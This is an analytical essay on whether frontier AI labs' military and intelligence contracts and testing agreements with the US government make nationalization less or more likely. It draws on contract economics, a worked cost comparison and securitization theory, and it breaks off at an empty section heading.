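# Whether AI labs' cooperation with the state forestalls or hastens nationalization

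## What counts as nationalization, and what the labs have offered the state

Nationalization usually means that a government takes a private company or industry into public ownership and runs it. Since 2024, researchers, officials and executives in the United States have argued over whether the federal government will nationalize the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over the same period, the labs voluntarily worked more closely with the government. They sold models to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, let government scientists test new models before public release, and described advanced AI as a matter of national security.

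This voluntary cooperation, or accommodation, has two opposite interpretations. On the forestalling view, it makes a takeover less likely, because a government that can already buy what it needs has little reason to bear the cost of owning the seller. On the hastening view, it makes state control more likely or deeper, because each contract and test strengthens the case for control, makes the state more dependent on the labs, and builds up the offices and procedures officials could use to control them.

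A state can gain ownership of a company and control over it separately, so a plain yes or no does not settle whether the company has been nationalized. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, a federal regulator took over the powers of the directors and shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies, while private investors kept their shares. In 2009 the US Treasury came to own about 60 percent of General Motors but left the carmaker's managers to run it day to day. A definition based only on changes of ownership would count General Motors as nationalized and miss the greater loss of independence at Fannie Mae.

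The same problem arises with AI. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, therefore sets aside the word "nationalization" and asks who has custody of a model, who may release it, who may use it and who has final authority. Seizing a company is then only the extreme end of a wide range of possibilities.

### A scale of state control

Ordered roughly by how far the state reaches into the company, the possibilities run as follows.

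1. A purchase contract. The state is a customer, and either side can walk away when the term ends. In June 2025 the Pentagon made an agreement with OpenAI for prototype AI systems, which the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) valued at $200 million.
2. Reporting and testing. Officials learn what a lab is building but cannot stop it. President Biden's executive order of 2023 obliged companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to notify the government and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order never required any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
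3. Control over customers or releases. Officials decide who may use a model, or when. In June 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, over a reported way around its safeguards, as The Cairo Review recounts.
4. Compelled priority. The state makes a company put government orders ahead of all others. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a law of 1950, gives the president this power. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how it might work on AI: the president compels labs to accept defense contracts and steers the supply of computing power to that work, until nobody outside the government's project has enough chips to train a frontier model. No company has changed hands, yet the result comes close to nationalization. Whether a president could go this far without Congress or the courts is an open question.
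5. Shares without votes. The state gains if the company grows in value and has no formal say in how it does so. The stake that the Trump administration took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 comes near to this. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.
6. Board seats. People whom the government has chosen vote on the company's decisions. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the American precedent, since the regulator went on to install new directors and chief executives.
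7. Full ownership. The state holds all or nearly all of the company. Washington formed the freight railroad Conrail in 1976 out of bankrupt northeastern lines and sold it to private investors in 1987.

The list's order is only rough. A stake without votes ranks above release control because it involves ownership, but it gives officials much less say over any particular model than the power to hold up a release. Conversely, some governments that privatized companies kept a good deal of control with almost no ownership by retaining a "golden share", a single special share that carries a veto over major decisions.

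Contracts are hard to place for a different reason, because a small pilot contract and one that neither side can practically leave may look much alike on paper. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move in stages. The government would first gain visibility into what the labs are doing, then set conditions on training and release, and then move to "operational integration", in which labs run classified development work and the military comes to depend on them. Outright nationalization would follow only if those stages failed or a crisis intervened. Contracts could fall anywhere from the very start of this sequence, for a small pilot, to near the end, for one that neither side can leave.

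### Soft nationalization and the government project

In August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis named the middle of this range "soft nationalization", a gradual process in which the government gains more control over a lab through many separate policy tools while the lab remains private. They expect officials to use these tools one after another as national security concerns grow, choosing whatever combination seems sufficient and is legally and politically feasible. They use "total nationalization" for the traditional kind, in which the government takes full ownership and control, and consider it possible as a last resort.

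Cheng and Katzke argue that nationalization would be a last resort because American policymakers credit private competition with the country's lead in AI and would hesitate to remove it. They say it would also be difficult in practice, because Google, Microsoft and Meta each had a market value above $1 trillion, their AI labs are closely integrated with the rest of their business, and shareholders would fight a seizure in court and in Congress. They also argue that the government can get what it wants more cheaply by other means.

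The last argument is the strongest. If officials believed that a lab was a few months from building a decisive weapon, the price of the shares and the prospect of lawsuits would not deter them for long, and their reluctance to interfere with markets would probably fade too. But even a badly frightened government would have to ask what owning the shares would add to the powers it could exercise without them.

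Cheng and Katzke sort the tools into thirteen groups under four headings. Within most groups, the tools range from ordinary regulation to something close to direct state management.

| Heading | Group of tools | Mild end | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
| | Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
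| | Projects and integration | One-off contracts | Merger of AI teams into a federal agency |
| Operational control | Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| | Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| | Uses | Reports on use and misuse | Government decision on every use |
| | Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of large clusters |
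| Security and containment | Personnel | Security clearances | State employment of key researchers |
| | Research and information | Classification of some research | State ownership of intellectual property |
| | Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory audits by government agencies |
| | Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in federal hands |
| Financial ownership and control | Shares | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |
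| | Profits and taxes | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

One of the thirteen groups covers shares in the lab itself. A government could choose the strongest options in nearly all the others, leaving the owners little to decide, without changing who owns the shares.

The illustrative scenarios that accompany the list follow the same pattern. In one, set in 2029, intelligence about Chinese drone swarms leads Washington to demand military work from the labs, require security clearances for their key staff and place representatives on their boards, but the labs remain private. The government buys a company outright only in the most extreme scenario, set in 2035. The company is a biotech startup rather than a frontier lab, and its AI system can design viruses that target chosen ethnic groups.

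Cheng and Katzke were arguing against a much more dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

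He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, would be a decisive military technology. In his view, private startups cannot protect it from Chinese espionage, and no democracy would leave it under the sole command of a chief executive. He also doubts that competing firms would slow down for safety when they needed to. He expects the government to be moved to act by a growing consensus among scientists and officials, together with a frightening demonstration or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs. He compares the change to March 2020, when a government that had dismissed the coronavirus shut down the country within weeks. He insists that he is mainly describing what will happen, though he plainly also thinks a government project is the least bad option.

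Cheng and Katzke read Situational Awareness as predicting that Washington would consolidate and nationalize all frontier research. But Situational Awareness allows that the project need not be "literal nationalization" and might resemble the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or take the form of a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies. Both accounts therefore allow companies to remain nominally private. Aschenbrenner expects a sudden change that ends with one project under one chain of command, while Cheng and Katzke expect several competing companies under gradually tighter controls.

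The idea of a single project has had official support from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body whose 2024 report to Congress called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But events up to the spring of 2026 fit the gradual account better. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his predictions dated May 2026, found no merger of labs, no trillions from Congress and no use of the DPA to set up a project. Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to 2028, so his forecast has not failed yet. But a Boeing-style contracting arrangement would satisfy it, which makes it easy to meet and is a reason to give a partial success less credit.

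### What the labs offered in 2024 and 2025

The main steps by which the labs opened themselves to the American state, in order of date:

- January 10, 2024. OpenAI dropped the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies and kept a ban on developing or using weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) brought the change to light.
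- June 26, 2024. Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use its Claude models for foreign intelligence analysis. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in force.
- August 29, 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records.
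- November 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defense and national security agencies and to their contractors, among them Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, presented this as part of a race with China.
- November 7, 2024. Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies through Amazon's cloud.
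- June 5, 2025. Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. It told The Washington Times (2025) and other outlets that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them.
- June 16, 2025. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, with a Pentagon pilot under a $200 million ceiling as its first partnership.
- July 14, 2025. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI's was the agreement already made public in June.

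In August 2025 the federal government's purchasing agency, GSA (2025), announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency. In September Meta extended access to Llama to allied governments. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) also promoted the company's work with Anduril on wearable equipment for soldiers.

The contract ceilings make these deals look larger than they were. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it owes far less at the start. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Department of Defense committed $1,999,998, about one percent of the ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, while Cheng and Katzke put the industry's private funding at more than $1 trillion. The Pentagon cannot have gained much financial leverage over the labs from these contracts. OpenAI charged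 only $1 per agency, so it presumably wanted its products used in government offices more than it wanted revenue.

OpenAI and the Pentagon described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) described the pilot as help with administrative operations and gave health care for service members, better purchasing data and cyber defense as examples. In its contract notice for the same agreement, the Pentagon described prototypes for national security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". A month later, the stated aim of all four awards was agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the CDAO regarded this as the next frontier after the generative tools it had spent some 18 months studying. These differences don't prove that OpenAI misdescribed its contract, which may well have begun with administrative work,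 but they do mean that a lab's own announcement is a poor guide to what an arrangement covers.

The testing agreements gave the state information but no veto. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The institute could suggest safety improvements, but the companies could still release a model regardless.

In nearly all of these arrangements, the state worked within rules that the lab wrote. Anthropic decided which agencies qualified for exceptions and which uses stayed off limits. OpenAI said that every Pentagon use had to comply with OpenAI's policies, and its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, still requires the company's review and approval for any national security purpose. Llama is a partial exception because Meta lets others download the model, so an agency that runs a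 copy in its own data center does not depend on Meta to keep the service going.

The labs kept changing their rules, though, mostly in the state's favor. OpenAI said in January 2024 that it wanted its policy to be clearer, and it still describes the revision that way in the changelog on its site, without mentioning the military. Its spokesperson also told The Intercept that the company had national security work in mind, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told the same outlet that the new wording replaced a clear prohibition with an emphasis on compliance with the law. In June 2024 Anthropic still prohibited malicious cyber operations, even for intelligence agencies. By October 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), it was planning to let the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, provided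 a human stayed in the loop.

By the end of 2025, the labs had given the state a great deal of access but had kept, on paper, the right to decide what it could be used for. The Pentagon challenged that right in early 2026, in its dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Who owns, who decides, what remains possible

Since ownership and control can part company, the events of 2024 to 2026 have to answer to more than one test.

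Ownership of the labs is the easiest criterion to check. Shares, votes and board seats are recorded, and a government purchase of a frontier lab would be public within hours. Offers of equity to the government, which came under active discussion in 2026, fall under ownership even when the equity carries no votes.

It is harder to tell who decides, and this matters more for most of what people fear or hope from nationalization. The decisions are what the military may use a model for, when the public gets it, who receives scarce computing power, and whether a lab can refuse a government customer and stay in business. A formal rule is good evidence of who decides, but not the only kind. If executives delay a release because an official phoned them, control has shifted to the state even though no statute or contract records it.

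Cooperation with the state may also affect which alternatives remain. Governments might agree to inspect or limit frontier AI together, or civilian agencies and legislatures might set the terms in place of defense and intelligence officials. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. OpenAI also holds Pentagon contracts. If those contracts make such a body harder to build, they could do so while every lab is still private, because the effect has little to do with who owns OpenAI's shares.

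The view that cooperation forestalls nationalization is most plausible if nationalization means state ownership, while the view that cooperation hastens it is most plausible if it means state control over the labs' decisions and the alternatives open to them. Both could turn out to be right if cooperation keeps the state from buying the labs but leaves them unable to refuse what it asks.

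## The case that cooperation makes a takeover unnecessary

People who think cooperation forestalls nationalization believe that willing companies can supply under contract everything the government wants from frontier AI. The government wants the best models for military and intelligence work, and confidence that a supplier cannot refuse, withdraw or alter a system that officers rely on. It also wants to keep spies away from the models and to deny the technology to rivals, above all China.

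Capability is the easiest of these to buy. The labs already compete to build the best model, so an agency with a contract gets the result without running the research. The labs also have reasons to accommodate the government that don't depend on a contract. As The Cairo Review observes, they need Washington's help with chips, power, permits, government sales and foreign markets. A company waiting for a permit, for example, has a reason to keep officials happy.

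China offers some support for the argument. Beijing can pressure its companies much more than Washington can, yet it has left its leading labs formally independent and steers them through procurement, licensing, standards and the supply of computing power. A takeover could drive away the researchers Beijing needs. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if, among other things, a lab became strategically indispensable while resisting the state's guidance. By the same logic, an indispensable lab that accepts guidance gives the state little reason to take such measures.

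Denying AI to rivals depends largely on export law, which applies to chips no matter who owns the labs. A lab may even want stricter controls than the government does. In January 2026 Washington was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. In an interview quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that a big mistake and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

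Private labs seem weakest at preventing theft. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. The government can write security rules into its contracts and require clearances for the people who work on them, but rules that protect only the Pentagon's copy of a model would achieve little, because a spy can steal the commercial version. The state would need rules for the whole company, which it could impose by regulation without buying shares.

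That leaves assured access, which the Pentagon also tried to obtain by contract. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy required officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own usage policy forbids it.

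### What Altman, Karp and Thompson argued

The argument became public around the start of March 2026. Anthropic had just refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on X and sensed a worry about nationalization behind many of them. He wrote that he had thought about it and that it did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory", and added that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. These remarks appear in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, a summary of a report by The New Stack. Altman did not claim that partnership would prevent nationalization, though readers could easily infer it from the two remarks together.

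Sam Altman thought an elected government should prevail over unelected companies, and he was "terrified" of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). This kind of deference could remove one motive for a takeover, because officials have less reason to fear that a company will defy the president if its chief executive thinks it shouldn't.

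Alex Karp runs Palantir, which builds data software for the military and intelligence agencies. At a Washington summit held by the venture capital firm a16z, he warned that if the technology industry takes away white-collar jobs and also turns on the military, it will bring about the nationalization of its technology (posted by a16z as *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race*, 2026). He predicted a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree on nothing except that the state should take over the industry.

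Karp's reasoning is about politics more than cost. He described the workers at risk of losing their jobs as mostly highly educated Democrats, who would be angry at the labs along with people already offended by the industry's treatment of the armed forces. Serving the military would remove only the second grievance. If job losses were enough to turn both parties against the labs, a good record with the Pentagon might not prevent nationalization. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes nationalization if investors lose faith in the labs, which military cooperation would not address.

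Karp also had a direct interest in the dispute. Palantir's main AI product runs on other companies' models, including Claude, and a ban on Anthropic could force Palantir to rebuild the product in the middle of its contracts (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). In April Palantir published a short manifesto, based on a book by Karp, which said that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). David Ulevitch, who runs a16z's fund for companies that serve American national interests, said he could not imagine putting himself in Amodei's position (Hoffman, 2026, *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*). All these people profit when technology companies work with the military, so although they may be right,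 their agreement is weak evidence for their view.

Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, made a harsher version of the argument on March 2. In a reply, Robert Wiblin called it the most influential version of the charge that Anthropic had been naive to resist. Thompson took Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons literally. He argued that if a private company developed such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every reason to destroy the company. He conceded that current models are not that powerful. But if they are becoming so, he argued, Anthropic must either accept a "subservient position" and leave decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

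Thompson agreed with the democratic objection to a company setting limits for the military, but he argued separately that a state will not tolerate an independent rival to its power, whether or not it should. The journalist Nilay Patel called this a case for fascism. Gruber (2026) quoted the same passage, read it as a case against government by corporations, and asked whether elected leaders or defense contractors should set defense policy.

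On either reading, a lab that takes Thompson's first option survives and its shareholders keep their shares, but its managers give up the final say over how the government uses their models. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People* makes the same objection to Karp, whose advice it sums up as telling companies to behave as though the government already owned them. Karp and Thompson give reasons to think that an obedient lab would stay in private hands, but much less reason to think that it would stay independent.

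### The defense industry as a model

The Cairo Review predicts a gradual escalation that would leave the labs in a position like the defense industry's. They would stay in private hands but employ people with security clearances and put the government's needs first in a crisis.

The defense industry shows how far Washington can reshape private companies without buying them. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a dinner in the fall of 1993, which became known as the Last Supper, to which the Pentagon invited about two dozen executives of leading contractors. William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, warned them that shrinking budgets would not support all of their companies. A wave of mergers followed, and the surviving companies remained private.

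Perry's warning carried weight because the Pentagon was the defense contractors' main customer. The frontier labs sell mostly to businesses and the public, so their Pentagon contracts give the government little financial leverage. Canceling orders could ruin a maker of fighter aircraft, but not OpenAI. To gain similar leverage over a lab, the government would have to rely on the lab's goodwill or use its legal powers.

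### When governments should contract and when they should own

Economists have studied this choice in other industries. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private company to do so. Their main example was prisons, but they also considered weapons, foreign policy and the armed forces.

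Hart and colleagues begin from the fact that contracts are incomplete. If a government could write down everything it wanted in every circumstance, it would get the same result from a contractor as from its own employees. It can't, so much depends on who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover. This power, which they call residual control, normally belongs to the owner.

In their model, one manager runs the facility that provides the service. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*. Improving quality brings a benefit of *β(i)*, after its own costs. The contract can specify neither kind of effort. Three formulas then show what is best for society and what each kind of manager has a reason to maximize:

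- Society as a whole: *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*
- A private owner: *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*
- A public employee: *½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*

The private owner keeps every dollar saved and ignores the damage to quality, so *b(e)* drops out of the formula. The owner has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and gets half of the improvement's value. A public employee needs permission for any change, and the government may be able to carry out the employee's idea without them. *λ*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the idea's value that depends on keeping that employee. A private owner therefore cuts costs too aggressively and puts somewhat too little effort into quality. A public employee puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality and, unless irreplaceable, does less for quality than the private owner.

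Private supply is better than public supply when innovation matters and a contract can limit the harm from cost-cutting. Hart and colleagues put weapons procurement in this category. A government can specify how a weapon must perform, and private designers have stronger incentives to invent a better one. An AI model bought for its capability looks similar, since an agency can test it before paying and the technology changes quickly. Shleifer later went further, arguing that governments can meet many social goals through contracts and regulation, without ownership.

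Foreign policy, by contrast, is better run by the government itself, because nobody could write a contract that set out in advance what American diplomats should do about every country. Each time the government changed its mind, it would need the contractor's agreement, and the contractor could demand a high price for it, a problem economists call hold-up. In principle, the government could auction the contract and make the winner pay in advance for this power, but few bidders would have enough money.

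Hold-up becomes dangerous when it involves the armed forces. Hart and colleagues imagine a company that owns the country's nuclear weapons and, in an emergency, threatens to withhold them unless the government pays a huge sum. Under public ownership, a general might still rebel, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. With a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late.

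A frontier model is like a weapon in that the Pentagon can specify and test much of the performance it wants now, and like foreign policy in that the Pentagon cannot list every use it will want in a future war. Security against theft raises the cost-cutting problem, because a lab that spends less on security keeps the savings while the country bears much of the loss if China steals the model. The need to guarantee wartime access and prevent theft is therefore a stronger argument for closer state control than the need for capable models.

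The forestalling view has two good replies, one of which is competition among labs. Hart and colleagues assume that the government is locked into a single facility, but in 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four labs. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI reached an agreement within days. Thompson thought replacing Anthropic with another supplier was a reasonable way to end the dispute. A lab's refusal does much less damage if a comparable model is available elsewhere, and more if one lab pulls far ahead.

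The other reply is that a state can acquire residual control over the use of something without owning it. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the right to run a prison may matter more than ownership of the building. An "any lawful use" clause similarly gives the military the final say over how it uses a model and leaves the shares, the research and the commercial business with the lab.

Such a clause still covers only the models that the lab supplies, so the Pentagon could have full use of one model without any right to its successor. During the March question session, someone asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. According to Slashdot, she said no and added, "We control which models we deploy."

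### A comparison of costs

A simple calculation shows what the forestalling argument needs in order to work. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose that officials can sign a contract, coerce the lab through legal orders, or take it over, and that they choose the option with the lowest total of

(chance of refusal × loss if refused) + cost of the option.

Suppose the state loses 100 if a lab refuses to provide a service. A contract costs nothing beyond the normal price of the service. Coercion brings a loss of 5 from lawsuits and ill will, and leaves an 8 percent chance that the lab still finds a way not to deliver. A takeover brings a loss of 30 and ends the risk of refusal. The lab's attitude affects only the chance that it will refuse under a contract, which is 50 percent for a reluctant lab and 10 percent for a cooperative one.

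| | Contract | Coercion | Takeover | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant lab | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.08 × 100 + 5 = 13 | 30 | Coercion |
| Cooperative lab | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.08 × 100 + 5 = 13 | 30 | Contract |

Cooperation changes the result, as the forestalling view predicts. With these numbers, a contract is the state's best option as long as the chance of refusal stays below 13 percent. But the state's best option with a reluctant lab is coercion, so by cooperating the lab avoids coercion rather than a takeover. Cooperation prevents a takeover only if coercion is unavailable, perhaps because the courts have blocked it. The state would then take over a reluctant lab, since a takeover comes to 30 and a contract to 50, but it would still choose a contract, at 10, with a cooperative lab.

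Using Cheng and Katzke's work to support the forestalling view runs into the same problem. They argue that tools short of a takeover will satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly all scenarios. But officials could use many of those tools on an unwilling lab. If Cheng and Katzke are right, a takeover is unlikely whether or not the labs cooperate.

The first response to Anthropic's refusal fits this pattern. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and ordered a supply-chain risk designation, but he did not propose to buy the company. A Fortune editor quoted by Slashdot described the threatened use of the act as "a sort of soft nationalization". On that description, a lab that cooperates may avoid this soft form of nationalization, but it does so by agreeing to much of what the state would otherwise have compelled.

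### Promises that neither side can make

The argument also depends on cooperation lasting, and a lab can't guarantee that it will never refuse. Anthropic had supplied American intelligence and defense agencies since 2024 and called its July 2025 Pentagon contract "a new chapter" in its support for national security. An official would have judged it one of the suppliers less likely to refuse. Yet eight months after that contract, the partnership had ruptured, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026).

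OpenAI has limits too. Altman pledged that the company would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he considers it unconstitutional. His employees may have stricter limits. About 100 of them and 856 Google employees signed an open letter urging their bosses to refuse the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. A chief executive may be unable to keep a sincere promise to the Pentagon if the researchers leave or the board appoints somebody else.

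A lab could make refusal harder by handing over a copy of its model, as Meta does with Llama. But when models improve every few months, the copy soon falls behind, and the government needs the lab's help again.

The state can't promise never to ask for more. Within six months of making awards to labs that had their own usage policies, the Pentagon was calling for contracts that allowed any lawful use. Congress, the courts or the administration's own lawyers can also change what counts as lawful, and no president can bind the next one. A lab's chance of refusing therefore depends on the request as much as on the lab's attitude. A lab that would refuse a tenth of this year's requests might refuse half of next year's without becoming less cooperative. Altman said the government had not threatened OpenAI, but he seemed to recognize the danger when he called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely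 scary precedent".

Some of the pressure for a takeover has little to do with the labs' attitude. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington toward harder control. Cooperation works well against one of them, the risk that officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability, because testing agreements give them earlier notice. It does nothing to prevent a Chinese breakthrough and little to stop a model from crossing a dangerous threshold in hacking or biology. It also makes the remaining development, military dependence on frontier models, more likely.

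Thompson's comparison with nuclear weapons is another problem for the forestalling view. If models did become as powerful as nuclear weapons, Hart and colleagues' reasoning about nuclear stockpiles would apply to them. A government would want the power to dismiss the people in charge as soon as it suspected them, and a lab's promise to obey would not provide that power. The forestalling view is more convincing for models that are very useful to the military than for models that could decide a war on their own.

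Altman may not think a government takeover would be bad. In the same week that he called one unlikely, he wrote that he had long thought it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project. Cooperation is supposed to help labs stay private, but a chief executive with Altman's doubts about private development might accept an invitation to join such a project. His company's close partnership with the government would make the move easier.

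## The case that cooperation prepares the way for state control

Cooperation may raise the damage that a lab's refusal would do and make a takeover easier to carry out, so a lab could become more obliging and still bring state control closer. The argument that cooperation forestalls nationalization omits these effects because it assumes that cooperation affects only the chance that the lab will refuse the government.

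Cooperation could prepare the way for state control through how the labs talk about AI, agencies' dependence on the labs' models, the staff and facilities that joint work requires, and the tendency of voluntary steps to become obligations.

### Describing AI as a threat to survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that whether an issue comes to justify extraordinary state power depends on what influential people say about the danger and whether others accept it, not on the danger alone. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, yet governments have suspended civil rights and gone to war over terrorism. The process, which Buzan and his co-authors called securitization, has four steps.

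1. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a member of the economic elite, declares that something is an urgent threat to survival.
2. The speaker names what needs protection. This is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or an animal species.
3. An audience accepts the claim. It may be the public, or a smaller group of political or military leaders. Until the audience agrees, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".
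4. The audience tolerates measures that it would reject in ordinary politics.

After the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015, President François Hollande told the French that they were at war with an army of jihadists and announced border controls and a state of emergency. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, counts this as a successful case of securitisation. In the following months, Hollande increased air strikes in Syria, and the security forces used controversial new powers at home.

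Lab leaders have made statements that fit the first two steps. In January 2026 Dario Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he thought a competent official would probably describe this to a head of state as the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever". This in effect gave officials the words for such a warning. On his website, Amodei has also compared AI's effect on policy to that of nuclear weapons on geopolitics.

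Anthropic was not alone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examined the large AI companies' responses to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, and found that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon appealed to national security even when arguing for open markets. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

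The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) separates two stories about AI. In one, AI may escape human control, so countries should slow down and govern it together. In the other, the United States is racing China, so it should speed up and avoid burdensome rules. Many of the leading companies tell both. Neither story alone supports control by a national government, but together they support the conclusion that the government should hold a technology too dangerous for companies to release freely and too valuable to share with foreigners.

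A lab probably cannot securitize anything by itself, though. E-IR gives the main role to people with the power to move an issue out of ordinary politics. It puts journalists, academics and think tanks in a secondary group, who influence how people see an issue but cannot order emergency measures. A lab's chief executive cannot order them either, so the labs' warnings can lead to securitization only if officials believe them and then persuade Congress or the public.

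*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, predicts that the second audience will be hard to convince about commercial AI, because people with direct experience of a technology weigh abstract threats against what they have seen. By that reasoning, officials would find it easier to securitize a restricted model that can break into computer networks than a chatbot that millions of people use to write emails.

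### Dependence on a supplier

An agency that has never used a lab's model loses little when the lab declines to sell it one. A refusal does more harm once analysts have built their daily work around the model. Staff lose practice in older methods, contractors write software for one company's system, and commanders plan on having the model's results. A refusal in the middle of an operation could then lead to deaths, even if the lab is no more likely to refuse than before.

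The Cairo Review predicts that the state will demand the right to override a supplier if models become central to cyber operations, targeting, logistics or warning of an attack. It also reports that Anthropic placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, to help with cyber operations against China.

Anthropic had already brought Claude into classified systems when it quarreled with the Pentagon in early 2026 over the company's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had stayed out of military work, those bans would not have restricted the military, and the Pentagon would have had little reason to fight them.

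A government might escape this dependence without taking over a lab. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, can give states a capability that no supplier can withdraw. But Grogan notes that most of the leading open reasoning models come from China, which makes them an awkward foundation for American military systems.

Grogan's argument challenges the hastening view in another way. He thinks governments take authority over every technology that alters the balance of power, whatever its makers do. If he is right, the labs' military work may affect when the state takes control and through which contracts, but it is not the underlying cause.

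### Clearances, secure sites and shared staff

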